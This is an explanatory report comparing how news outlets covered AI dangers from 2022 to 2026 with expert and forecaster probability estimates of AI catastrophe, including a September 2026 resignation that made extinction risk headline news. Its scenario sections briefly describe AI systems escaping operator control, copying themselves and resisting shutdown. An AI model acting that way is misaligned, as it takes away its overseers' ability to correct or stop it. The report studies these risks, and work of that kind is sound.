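# News coverage of AI catastrophe compared with expert probability estimates

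## What would it mean for news coverage and expert estimates to disagree?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harms ranging from a biased loan decision to, in the worst scenarios, the death of everyone alive. News organisations rank these dangers by attention, publishing many articles about some and hardly any about others. Expert panels rank them by likelihood and severity, using surveys, forecasting tournaments and similar exercises, so the two rankings need not agree.

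Critics of the press usually say that it dwells on far-fetched scenarios. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, has described "sensationalist coverage focused on killer robots" alongside good reporting. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the communication researcher Nick Diakopoulos spoke of "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". The complaint contains two claims. The first is that the news gives most attention to dangers that informed people rate as less serious. The second is that this draws research money, safety tests and laws towards the wrong dangers. The second claim also requires evidence that coverage influences these decisions, because legislators may ignore the press or choose badly for other reasons.

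### Four quantities

People who say that the news exaggerates a risk are comparing the attention it gets with something else, often without making clear what that is. Four quantities are easy to confuse.

Share of coverage is the percentage of articles that report a given risk. It is one measure of salience, the attention a risk gets; audience size is another. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) calculates the percentage of each country's articles that report each type of risk. One article can report several risks, so the shares add up to more than 100%. A risk's share can fall even as more articles report it, if coverage of AI as a whole grows faster.

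Probability is the chance that an event happens within a stated period. Severity is how much damage it does if it happens. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. An invented example shows how far these can come apart:

| | Fault in hospital software | Engineered epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coverage | 20% | 2% |
| Probability over five years | 50% | 0.1% |
| Severity | 100 deaths | 1 million deaths |
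| Expected harm | 50 deaths | 1,000 deaths |

Journalists in this imaginary world give the software fault ten times as much attention as the epidemic. That order is right by probability but wrong by expected harm, which is twenty times greater for the epidemic. The expected harm result depends on a very small probability. If the chance of the epidemic were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, its expected harm would drop to 10 deaths and the journalists' order would be right by both measures. The order by expected harm flips at 1 in 20,000, and nobody could tell from historical records whether the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is above or below that.

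Expected harm is the usual basis for setting priorities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and to spread their effort in proportion. Expected harm is a less obvious basis for deciding what a newspaper should cover. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative reporters with exposing the Dutch child benefit scandal and the flaws of COMPAS, an American algorithm that predicts reoffending. Neither case would rank high on a list of possible catastrophes, yet exposing such hidden harms can be worth more than another article about a well-known danger. Expected harm also doesn't settle how to spend money, because a large risk may be one that nobody knows how to reduce. Saeri and colleagues asked their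 experts how bad each risk was but left open how much any remedy would help.

### The main scenarios

Most discussions of AI catastrophe draw on six kinds of scenario. One is misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with AI. In catastrophic cases, an attacker uses an AI system to help design a biological weapon, or to write malware and run cyberattacks on a scale human hackers could not manage.

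Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against their operators' intentions and that nobody can readily stop. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that definitions differ even on whether humans could regain control. They sorted published scenarios by severity and persistence (how hard the harm would be to interrupt). "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. A headline about AI escaping control could therefore refer to anything from a containable incident to human extinction.

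In military escalation, AI makes a conflict between states more likely, faster or deadlier. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a hypothetical great-power war in the 2030s, fought with biological and nuclear weapons and amplified by automated weapons systems, that kills at least 600 million people. In a failure of critical infrastructure, an AI system that helps run a power grid or payment network introduces an error that spreads. This can happen without an enemy or a disobedient machine.

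Concentration of power means that AI lets a few companies, governments or individuals escape the checks that others place on them. Saeri and colleagues relay the argument that rulers and employers today need other people's labour and consent, and that strikes and votes will lose their force as AI reduces the need for both. Finally, gradual social or economic damage can mean that inequality grows, jobs get worse, people lose a shared picture of the facts, or they hand over decisions they used to make themselves. Such damage is hard to fit into a breaking-news story or a forecasting question because it has no specific date and often no death toll.

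### Thresholds and dates

A probability of "catastrophe" means little unless the reader knows the catastrophe threshold, the size of harm that an event must reach to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers to two questions about AI-caused disasters from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median for 2050 was 1% if AI advances slowly up to 2030 and 5% if it advances rapidly. A journalist who quotes the 62% and a sceptic who quotes the 1% could therefore seem to disagree even though both figures come from the same panel.

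Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. Their financial threshold is almost identical to the lower LEAP threshold, but their threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe for Saeri's experts and a "major harm event" for the LEAP panel, but it would not count in a tournament limited to events with some 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make their figures hard to compare with those of tournaments. They also doubt that their own thresholds are equally severe, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

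Readers also need to know the date by which an estimate applies. If the yearly chance of an event is a constant *h*, the chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. A 10% chance over five years is then equivalent to about 2% a year, or 41% over twenty-five years. But a constant rate is a poor assumption because AI changes so fast, so there is no safe way to convert an estimate for 2030 into one for 2100. Some estimates are also conditional on slow or rapid progress, or on governments taking no new precautions.

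The figure people mention most in conversation, p(doom), often lacks all of this. It is informal shorthand for one person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent ruin. Two people with the same p(doom) may have different outcomes and time frames in mind.

### How researchers elicit a probability

Insurers estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities or ratings. Its three common formats differ in what happens after a participant gives a first answer.

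In an ordinary survey, each person answers alone, and the organisers publish the median or the mean. This is cheap and can reach many people, but the answers of anyone who misreads the question stay in the data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a more ambitious survey, which runs for three years so that changes of mind become visible. Its panel includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the term "superforecaster" first referred to the most accurate 2% of participants in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

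In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons, without names, and may revise their own. Anonymity reduces the influence of famous colleagues, and exchanging reasons clears up disagreements that came only from misunderstanding. Saeri and colleagues ran three such rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three. For each risk within their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The average number of points given to "catastrophic" is the panel's probability, in percent, of catastrophe over five years.

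The same points also yield a mean severity between 1 and 5, but this mean can rank risks differently from expected harm because the scale's steps are equal while the deaths they represent grow by orders of magnitude. Suppose an expert puts all 100 points for one risk on "substantial", which for physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties. The mean is 3.0. For a second risk, the expert puts 90 points on "minor" and 10 on "catastrophic", so the mean is only 2.3. But the second risk carries a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, which is an expected toll above 100,000.

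Forecasting tournaments score participants on questions whose answers will later be known. They use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. A well-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A weakness of this formula is that it barely penalizes large relative errors about rare events. Saying 1% when the true chance is 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but it raises the expected score by only about 0.00008.

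Catastrophes pose a worse problem because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, and nobody would be left to score it after an extinction. Karger and colleagues therefore favour reciprocal scoring, in which organisers put highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. This produces scores within days. If the rules discourage collusion and lazy guessing, the best way to predict another thoughtful team's forecast is to think hard about the question. But the method rewards agreement with other skilled forecasters, so two teams that share a mistake will both score well. Tournaments are valuable mainly because they check forecasts against what happens, and they are least able to do that for the catastrophes discussed here.

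The best-known example is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months trying to persuade one another (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

### A common list of risks

Comparing newspapers with experts requires sorting both into the same categories, which the MIT risk taxonomy provides. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected existing classifications of AI risk, chose the one that fitted best, and changed its categories where risks did not fit. They started with 43 documents and later added more. By March 2026, when Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) published a journal version, *The AI risk repository*, the database held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 narrower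 categories.

| Domain | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | 2 | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Cyberattacks and weapons; disinformation; fraud |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance; loss of human autonomy |
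| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Concentration of power; inequality; racing between developers |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; unreliable systems |

Allaham and colleagues used this taxonomy to classify news articles, and Saeri and colleagues used it for their experts' ratings. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes an effort to map more than 1,000 governance documents, such as laws and policies, to taxonomies that include AI risks.

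Allaham and colleagues sorted news into the taxonomy's seven domains, while Saeri's experts rated its 24 individual risks, so the two can only be compared by domain. The misuse domain includes both telephone scams and biological weapons, and a high share of coverage could come from either. Some risks also overlap across domains. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count as "cyberattacks and weapons", because a person uses it, or as "dangerous capabilities", which covers the same ability whether the harm comes from malice, the system's own aims or an accident. Military escalation and infrastructure failure have no category of their own. The first is split between weapons and racing, and the second among security flaws, unreliable systems and deliberate attacks. A study that follows the taxonomy can therefore miss even a large mismatch between coverage and expert estimates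 for either scenario.

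## Which AI dangers does the news report most?

From 2022 to 2024, English-language news outlets wrote far more about AI's effects on jobs and society, and about people misusing it, than about threats to human survival. The best evidence comes from two studies by Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos. Most of the articles they counted were about more ordinary harms, although Diakopoulos had complained that Hollywood influences the public's idea of AI. Both studies end in October 2024. In September 2026 a researcher's resignation made the odds of human extinction headline news, so the older figures need to be checked against newer coverage.

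### Six countries, seven kinds of harm

Allaham and colleagues studied news coverage in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched GDELT, a database that monitors online news worldwide, for articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that used any of 40 terms. They took 31 of the terms from phrases that recurred in New York Times articles about AI, and nine from reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news about AI failures. The terms range from "ChatGPT" and "deepfake" to "driverless car" and "predictive policing".

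The search returned 921,057 links. Removing press-release sites and news aggregators left 178,172, and the team's software could download 31,252 of those, or 17.5%. The rest were no longer online or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, did most of the reading in three steps. It first picked out the 20,935 articles that described an effect of an AI system, good or bad. It then summarised each negative effect in a sentence, producing 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles. Finally, it assigned each summary to one of the seven domains of the MIT risk taxonomy, or to "other".

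The researchers checked GPT-4o's work against their own judgment. Its F1 score was 0.82 for the first step, picking out articles, and 0.90 for the last step, assigning domains, each on a random sample of 300. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds), and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4o's summaries were satisfactory for 48 of the 50 articles that the researchers checked by hand.

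The table shows the percentage of harm-reporting articles in each country that mention each domain.

| Domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
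| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human–computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

In the US, 37.3% of these articles reported socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31.1% malicious use and 20.0% AI system safety problems. The top two were the same in South Africa, but malicious use came first in the other four countries. The differences between countries were statistically significant for every domain except privacy and security.

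The percentages would be much lower as shares of all AI news, because about 60% of the downloaded articles reported no harm. Across the six countries, socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 36% of the articles that reported harm, but in 14% of all the downloaded articles.

The figures for countries with fewer articles are also uncertain. South Africa contributed 206 articles, so chance alone could move its 45% by about 7 percentage points either way. The Daily Maverick published 72% of those articles, and the Jerusalem Post published 71% of Israel's 266, so the figures for these two countries may reflect those newspapers more than national coverage.

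The breadth of the domains is a bigger problem for anyone interested in catastrophe. This became obvious when the researchers compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets reported misuse in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-leaning outlets, and discrimination and toxicity in 36.1%, compared with 24.9%. Left-leaning outlets reported socioeconomic and environmental harm more often, in 36.7% of their articles, compared with 25.7% for right-leaning outlets.

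Much of the misuse that conservative journalists described was political, such as government efforts to "make AI woke", rather than terrorism or hacking. Left-leaning outlets warned that AI could spread far-right content, and very few of their articles mentioned AI advising terrorists on biological weapons. "Discrimination" could also mean different things, such as Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour in right-leaning coverage, or mortgage software that disadvantaged applicants of colour in left-leaning coverage.

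In covering AI system safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots with easily broken safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about dangerous capabilities, loss of control and human extinction. But right-leaning outlets published only 5.8% of the American articles, so they had little effect on the national figures.

### Existential risk in 27 countries

Measuring coverage of extinction requires a separate category for it, which *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) created. The study used the same period, news database and language model but searched more broadly, and collected 42,853 articles from 27 countries. American outlets published 43% of them. GPT-4o found at least one harm in 16,312 of the articles.

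This time the researchers began with a list of risks that other scholars had compiled from government and company policies. The list did not include existential risk. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harm summaries by hand, agreeing almost perfectly, and added 16 new categories, including existential risk and environmental risk. They then merged all the categories into 12 broad groups and asked GPT-4o to sort the same summaries.

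GPT-4o did worse on this task than on the seven-domain one, with an average F1 of 0.60. The researchers therefore reported results only for the six groups in which it found at least 70% of the true cases.

| Group | Share of harm-reporting articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election deception, damage to journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
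| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech, weapons instructions |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, mining |

Existential risk came fifth of six, with 7.24%. That is about 1,180 articles in 34 months, or fewer than 3 in every 100 AI articles the team downloaded.

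The true rank of existential risk was probably lower, because the researchers dropped several common groups. In the hand-sorted sample, 38 of the 1,060 summaries were about existential risk, which places it eighth of 12. System and operational risks had 129, and governance, information and usability risks each had more than 38.

The share may also be a little high. GPT-4o found 95% of the existential summaries in the test sample, but a quarter of the summaries it labelled existential were about something else, so it counted about 48 where the human coders counted 38. If it made similar errors across the whole collection, the real share is closer to 6%.

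However, "existential" is narrower than "catastrophic". Instructions for building chemical or biological weapons fell under content safety, and economic deception and financial instability fell under societal risks. Finding the share of articles about any disaster with a million deaths would require adding part of those two groups, but the published figures don't show how large a part.

Coverage of existential risk varied modestly by region. It appeared in 9.0% of articles in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America, and African outlets covered it least. Right-leaning outlets worldwide mentioned it in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. The share was 23.1% among right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but the sample contained very few of their articles.

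Allaham and colleagues concluded that journalists cared more about tangible, present harms than about what public figures said about superintelligence. They saw "little evidence" that journalists had given in to doomsday rhetoric. That seems right for the period and outlets they covered, because even if GPT-4o had missed half of the articles about existential risk, their share would have stayed below 15%.

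### What an article count misses

Both samples lean towards free websites. Forbes supplied about 10% of the American articles in the six-country study, more than the New York Times and the public broadcaster NPR combined. Readers who pay for a newspaper may get a different mix of stories. All the articles were in English, even for countries where most people read news in other languages, and none came from Latin America.

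In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues also left out sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated as conspiracy-minded or otherwise questionable. This exclusion matters more for this topic because it removes some of the sites where one would most expect to read about AI catastrophe. It makes sense for a study of political leaning, but it means the 7.24% figure describes fairly respectable journalism.

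The method also gives every mention equal weight. An investigation of extinction risk that spends one sentence on unemployment counts once as existential and once as societal. A lead story on a national news site counts as much as a short item with few readers. Because the researchers pooled 34 months of coverage, a few weeks of intense reporting would barely change the totals.

For these reasons, the studies cannot rule out that extinction stories were the ones people saw and remembered, even if their measurements are accurate.

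### A friendly press or a frightened one?

Other researchers have measured the tone of AI coverage, and many found it rather favorable to the industry. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' review of 30 studies, which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". In *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a summary of 12,000 articles from 2025 by the media-monitoring firm CARMA, 57% of coverage was positive and chief executives made up 43% of the leading commentators. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) found a similar tone in 498 hand-coded articles about AI in Danish companies, 47% of which were positive.

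Leading American newspapers seem to be more guarded. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek and colleagues, 2026) analysed 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published in the year before generative AI took off. Reporters mostly wrote cautiously about everyday uses and current effects, and wrote less about speculative futures. Articles were more positive when only developers or vendors were talking about their own tools. This fits the complaint about industry influence, but the sample is small and predates the public argument over extinction.

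*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) tested whether American coverage is unusually alarmed about AI. It used 8,924 AI articles and 4,000 articles on other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models wrote a one-sentence moral for each story and rated its tone. North American stories more often had morals about risk, greed and scepticism, and less often about progress or cooperation.

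But North American journalists were even more negative about other subjects. Their AI articles had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 40.8% for their other articles. North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. Most of the difference therefore comes from the usual tone of North American journalism rather than special alarm about AI. The two language models often produced different keywords for the morals, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any particular lesson.

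More recent coverage has become more negative, but until the summer of 2026 it was not apocalyptic. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), another CARMA study, examined 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026, published by 500 outlets in 45 markets. Positive coverage had fallen from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and negative coverage had risen from 13% to 28%. The study tracked 16 recurring narratives, including "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control". Neither was among the top four, which were productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the international arms race.

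Among the objections to AI that Sanchis found in the news, a vague category of "ethical concerns" was the largest at 32%, followed by job losses at 13%, monopoly power at 9%, and military use and privacy at 8% each. Loss of human oversight was the main risk discussed in 2025, but attention then moved to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. CARMA advises corporate communications departments, and its categories are better suited to studying reputation than catastrophe. Still, if doomsday stories had dominated the news by June 2026, a study of this size should have detected them.

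The AI Incident Database also shows how the mix of reported harms has changed. It merges all reports of one event into a single entry, so it counts the separate harms journalists uncovered, not how much space they gave them. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article, reports that entries rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Researchers used a language model to sort the entries by type of harm. Reports of malicious use, especially scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. There were more incidents of people being harmed through their own use of chatbots, including cases of delusions.

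These trends suggest that misuse now makes up a larger share of the news than it did in the six-country study, and discrimination a smaller share. An editor at the database told Booth that some of the growth reflects closer attention from journalists. The database also can't include extinction, because it only records events that have happened.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that covers AI hazards as well as actual harms. The monitor's data come from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups reports of the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents seem to get more media attention than before but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

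### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at its rival OpenAI. He accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build systems that could improve themselves.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as intended) at Anthropic, publicly supported him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon's announcement had passed 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* the same week. By 13 September it had 169 million, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog. That was 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's well-known earlier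 resignation from OpenAI received.

Axios pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, had already spoken of a 10–20% chance of extinction, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Such opinions now reached people who had never heard of p(doom), and they learned that the builders of a technology they used every day gave it a sizeable chance of killing them. Axios compared this to a Boeing safety chief announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

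Mainstream outlets then had to explain the probability estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described the main scenarios, from engineered weapons to AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown. It listed personal estimates ranging from 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, and quoted Hinton calling all such figures wild guesses. It also explained that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The article was more careful than its headline suggests, but it still listed estimates together that cannot be compared.

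Television covered the story too. On 14 September, the American networks ABC and NBC opened their evening news with fears about AI, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). Bonilla called it the "consensus top story" of the day and thought that only CBS had let viewers decide for themselves. He was writing for NewsBusters, a conservative site that exists to criticise the mainstream media, and he suspected a campaign to help AI companies write their own regulations. His judgment of the tone is partisan, but it is easy to check which story opened a broadcast. The story was also covered abroad, for example in the Indian newspaper profile *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

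Critics on the left disliked the coverage as much as Bonilla did. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), in the Intercept, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI in warfare while executives get rich. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) accused the press of spending weeks falsely telling people that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone. Bode accepted that rushed adoption of AI could kill many people, but thought the news had not been about that risk. *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), in the Irish Times, complained more mildly that the coverage gave readers few answers.

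Bode and Lennard were right that extinction had become a dominant story that month, but their complaint poorly describes AI news in the preceding years, when existential risk was a minor topic. Lennard's point about data centres is better supported. In the 27-country study, environmental harm, which includes energy and water use, appeared in only 1.9% of harm-reporting articles, about a quarter of the share for existential risk. The prominence of extinction in September does not show that it replaced reporting on other harms, such as those to jobs or from surveillance, because the extinction stories may have been additional coverage.

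### Do the older shares still hold?

The CARMA study of 2026 ends ten weeks before Coxon resigned, so it does not measure how much that September's coverage changed the figures. For a rough estimate, suppose that existential risk kept its old share of 7.24% for eleven months of a year and appeared in half of all articles about AI harms in the twelfth. Its share for the year would be 10.8% if every month had the same number of articles, or 13.8% if the twelfth month had twice as many as each of the others. Existential risk would overtake content safety but remain below cognitive risks and far below societal risks.

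Even one dramatic month would not have turned AI news as a whole into doomsday news. A lasting change would require journalists to keep returning to the subject, which they may well do now that senior people at the leading companies discuss it openly. The old shares are useless for September itself, but they remain the best figures available for 2022 to 2024. They probably still reflect extinction's minor place in coverage from 2025 and early 2026, though perhaps not the exact order of the other harms.

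The same calculation shows why a topic's share of articles can mislead. If a thousand articles about AI and jobs have 2,000 readers each, and ten articles about extinction have a million each, jobs get 99% of the articles but extinction gets five times as many readings. Something like this may have happened in September, when one announcement and a few television bulletins reached more people than a typical year of articles about biased algorithms.

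However, reach is hard to measure. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, perhaps several times for the same person, whether or not anyone reads or believes it. Coxon's 169 million views were also for his own words, not a news report. Publishers rarely release readership figures for individual articles, and adding up television viewers, website visits and social media views would count many people several times.

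Article share is the better measure for testing the accusation that journalists neglect everyday harms, because that accusation is about what newsrooms produce. By that measure it was false through 2024, except about environmental harm, and there is no sign that it had become true more generally by mid-2026. The accusation that the public hears mainly about doomsday is about exposure, so testing it requires figures on reach. Nobody has compiled those systematically, but the accusation was plausible for at least September 2026.

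## How likely do experts and forecasters think an AI catastrophe is?

Most experts expect AI to cause a serious disaster by 2050, but they think one is unlikely to kill a large part of humanity. The best recent figures come from the ninth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The table compares the panel's medians with those from the XPT, the institute's 2022 tournament.

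| Threshold | Forecasters | Date of survey | Assumed progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | None | – | 62% | – |
| | LEAP superforecasters | May–June 2026 | None | – | 70% | – |
| | LEAP public | May–June 2026 | None | – | 35% | – |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
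| | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| | XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | None | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | XPT AI experts | June–October 2022 | None | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | None | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | XPT AI experts | June–October 2022 | None | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The death thresholds are so far apart that the less likely events account for almost all the expected deaths. Counting only the minimum toll, a 62% chance of 50 deaths gives 31 expected deaths. Experts put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity at 1% for 2050 if AI advances slowly, which gives about 8 million. The two expected tolls would be equal only if that 1% were about 1 in 26 million.

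### Who the experts are

LEAP's experts are people a government might plausibly consult. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute listed highly cited AI researchers, people who wrote top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and it let the people it invited recommend others. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

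Only 280 of the 4,013 people on the lists, about 7%, had completed a survey, and those who volunteer may be unusually worried about AI or unusually excited by it. Murphy and colleagues looked for such a bias and found one. Some 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. Employees of leading AI companies were underrepresented, making up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees.

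The institute corrects for both imbalances by giving some answers more weight. This barely changed the results of the first three waves, which suggests that the movement's members did not account for them. But weighting works only for traits the institute has recorded. If the economists who answer are more alarmed than those who don't, weighting by age, employer and ideology won't reveal it.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys and superforecasters $1,000, and the institute adds prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Each survey has five or six questions, so a typical expert spends about eight minutes on each question. That is a long time for an opinion survey but a short time to estimate the chance of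 mass death by 2100. The accuracy prizes are also a weak incentive on such a question because the answer can't be checked in time to award them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP repeated a question for the first time in its eighth wave. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040. The catastrophe figures in the table come from a single wave, so they don't show a trend yet.

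### The smaller disaster

The lower threshold is not hard to reach, since many airliner crashes kill more than 50 people. Forecasters also considered a period of more than 24 years, during which AI will probably spread into many more of the systems people depend on.

The institute asked experts and superforecasters when such an event would happen, if it happened at all. Both groups gave a 50% chance that it would be by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would be by 2031. Multiplying these by their overall estimates gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031 for experts, and 35% and 18% for superforecasters. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the exact median of the product, but they put the event nearer than "by 2050" suggests.

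Superforecasters are slightly more worried than specialists here, although they were far less worried in the 2022 tournament. They doubted then that AI would kill a tenth of humanity or more, which is compatible with expecting it to cause smaller disasters.

The public's 35% is little more than half the experts' figure. If alarming news had led people to exaggerate AI's dangers, we would expect the public's figure to be higher than the experts'. It is probably lower because the public expects AI to have less effect overall, including less harm. In the panel's early waves, experts gave a 32% chance that AI would prove at least as important as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and the public gave 22%.

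This comparison covers only the smaller event, and the institute made it three months before extinction became headline news. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 16 September 2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents said there was a moderate risk. That result doesn't contradict LEAP's, because people can call a risk moderate whether they think its probability is 1% or 30%, and the poll followed a week of alarming coverage. But a writer could describe the same public as complacent or terrified depending on which question they chose.

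### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP asked experts to estimate the probability of the larger catastrophe assuming different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' median estimate is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for both 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030 (1% compared with 0.08%).

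Optimists and pessimists both wrote that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about how bad a catastrophe would get. Some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before any event could kill 10% of humanity.

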